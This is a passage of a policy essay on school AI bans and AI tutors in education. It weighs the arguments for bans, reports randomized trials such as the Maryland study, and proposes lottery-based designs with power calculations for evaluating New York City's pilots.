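In *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, Illingworth (2026) opposes school bans but first gives good reasons for them. A district can't lawfully pass children's data to a company it hasn't assessed, and blocking everything may be the only legal policy it can afford. A ban also applies to every child, whereas guidance depends on the teacher and the family.

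His main objection is that a ban ends supervised use of AI at school without stopping unsupervised use elsewhere. A child with a knowledgeable parent can still use it with guidance at home, while a child whose only supervised access was at school "loses the supervision and keeps the phone". He cites a Pew survey from late 2024 in which 31% of Black and Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22% of White teenagers. The survey didn't measure whether teenagers had an adult's help, so it supports only part of the argument.

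Illingworth compares AI bans to abstinence-only sex education. In a randomized trial with more than 2,000 teenagers, four such programs had no effect on abstinence. The comparison is loose because those programs tried to persuade teenagers, while a filter blocks software on a device.

Both sides also appeal to phone bans. Friedler and Turner Lee cite improved grades, while Illingworth cites a national working paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which lockable pouches greatly reduced phone use but had almost no effect on test scores on average. Neither result transfers easily to AI, because a phone mainly distracts students from their work, while a chatbot can do it for them.

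Gould (2026) reports in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that supporters of AI education in New York argue that school is the ideal place to learn to use AI, because teachers can offer support and safeguards. This is plausible but needs testing. For the argument to hold, what students do in class would have to improve how they use AI at home. In the experiment by Franco and colleagues, written guidance changed students' habits but did not raise their exam scores.

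### What a school filter can do about AI at home

A filter works on school devices, networks and accounts, but much of the homework copying happens elsewhere. Suppose the filter stops only a share f of students' AI use and has a fixed cost c, such as staff time and lost lessons, expressed in SD per student. Restriction is then better when

p > (B + c/f) / (B + H).

With the starting values and c = 0.01 SD, the threshold is 37% if the filter stops all use, 40% if it stops half, and 67% if it stops a tenth. A filter that stops very little is therefore worth having only if harm is likely. Even these thresholds are too low, because they assume that the filter reduces helpful and harmful use in the same proportion. In practice, a school filter is more likely to stop a supervised exercise than copying at home.

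A filter can still protect class time, when students can practice without help. At home, schools have more control over what they reward than over whether students use AI. Graded practice gave the Turkish students a reason to copy, so a teacher could leave homework ungraded and give a short unaided quiz on it the next day. Some students would then skip the homework, so schools should test such changes too. A trial of grading rules would address AI use at home more directly than another trial of a tutor, and would cost little.

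### Testing before the rollout

The University of Maryland planned to give its 40,000 students an AI assistant, but Provost Jennifer King Rice asked for a study first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In fall 2025, researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,379 students.

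The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials selected by instructors, who could set it to give direct instruction or to tutor. In sections of the same course, access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD). Students with access were active on the course website on fewer days, and their recorded participation, which included assignments, quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 SD. Users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

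The trial has weaknesses. It included only thirty instructors, so one unusual course can shift the average. Final grades are also a poorer measure of learning than an unaided test. They usually count assignments and quizzes, so students who submitted less could have lost marks without having learned less. The study is a working paper. Still, before all 40,000 students had the assistant, the trial gave the university good reason not to assume that the tool was harmless.

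A trial with an opt-out, a comparison group and a rule for stopping early exposes fewer students to a bad tool than an ordinary rollout does. Critics object to treating students as test subjects. AIM for NYC's October 2026 petition, *Cancel the High School Pilots*, argues that students shouldn't have to "beta test AI" for the benefit of billionaires. The objection is fair when participation is compulsory and nobody measures the results. But cancelling trials doesn't end the experimenting. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that every university and instructor is already trying out AI in some way, mostly without learning anything others could use.

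### How to build a test into a policy

When more schools want a tool than can have it at once, a lottery can decide who starts first. The schools still waiting form the comparison group, and nobody loses a tool they would otherwise have had. The 19-university trial worked this way, with some instructors waiting a term. The comparison ends when the waiting group gets the tool, so the wait should be long enough to measure learning, preferably a full school year.

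Another study by Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, followed 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona whose schools offered Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week on it scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study had no lottery, and Barshay cautions that the students who used Goblins more may simply have been more motivated. A lottery would have removed that doubt with about the same amount of testing.

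The main outcome should be a test taken without AI, as Barnard and colleagues recommend, ideally repeated some months later. Before the trial begins, the researchers should register the test, its date and the analysis. The contract should require the company to share usage records, with students' names removed, so that researchers can tell whether a tool was ineffective or simply not used. It should also require notice of major updates, since a result for the autumn version may not apply to the version used in spring.

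Accelerate follows part of this model. In the 2025–26 school year, it paired AI companies with independent researchers for studies covering about 21,000 students in 14 states. The companies and districts agreed to the studies before knowing the results, and Accelerate has promised to publish a synopsis of each one. But it funded studies that compare users with similar non-users, without random assignment.

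Officials should also decide in advance what result would change their minds. In November 2026, Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* presented a study of LitLab, which scores children as they read aloud. Children from kindergarten to second grade whose teachers used it outperformed similar children on Arkansas's literacy test by two to three months of reading growth. Accelerate calls the result promising but says such a large effect over a short period needs further study. It is hard to say whether this is the kind of evidence Mamdani was asking for, because the city had not published a standard. A standard requiring random assignment would exclude the study, whose comparison may have missed differences between the children's teachers.

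Finally, bans and purchasing contracts should both have end dates. A ban without one can outlast the product that prompted it, and so can a contract that renews automatically. But an end date helps only if new evidence is due before then.

### Could New York's pilots answer the question?

New York City's high-school pilots, as the city has described them, could not show whether the five products improve learning. Any high school may apply, and officials review each application individually, according to New York City Public Schools. Schools that apply probably have more enthusiastic teachers than schools that don't. The city has announced neither a lottery nor a comparison group, and its evaluation plan is still in development. Critics quoted by K-12 Dive are right that the pilots lack clear product evaluations and learning objectives.

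The city could fix much of this without spending more on software. Each school may enter up to five classes, Hidalgo notes. A school could instead nominate ten similar classes and let a lottery choose five. Twenty schools would then provide 100 classes with a given product and 100 without. If class averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 after adjusting for earlier scores, the standard error is

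0.25 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.035 SD,

which gives 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. The city could announce beforehand that it will keep a product if the estimate is above 0.02 SD, drop it if the estimate is below −0.07 SD, and otherwise test it for another year. With a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, the first limit would rule out a loss larger than 0.05 SD, and the second would mean that the product had done harm.

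The short sessions are a bigger obstacle, because students will use Quill for only about 15 minutes a week. In Tennessee, an extra 30 minutes of practice a week was associated with a gain of about 0.06 SD, so half as much might add 0.03 SD. The city would need about 11 times as many classes to detect that. It could instead test the specific skills Quill teaches, such as supporting a claim with evidence, where the effect should be larger. A general exam could still reveal serious harm, but such brief use is unlikely to cause much.

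High-school pilots also cannot show whether the moratorium helps younger children. The moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at the same time, so the city has no unrestricted schools of its own for comparison. When the moratorium ends, the city could still create a comparison by first allowing a few reviewed tools in randomly chosen schools that want them, then testing all the students without AI a year later.
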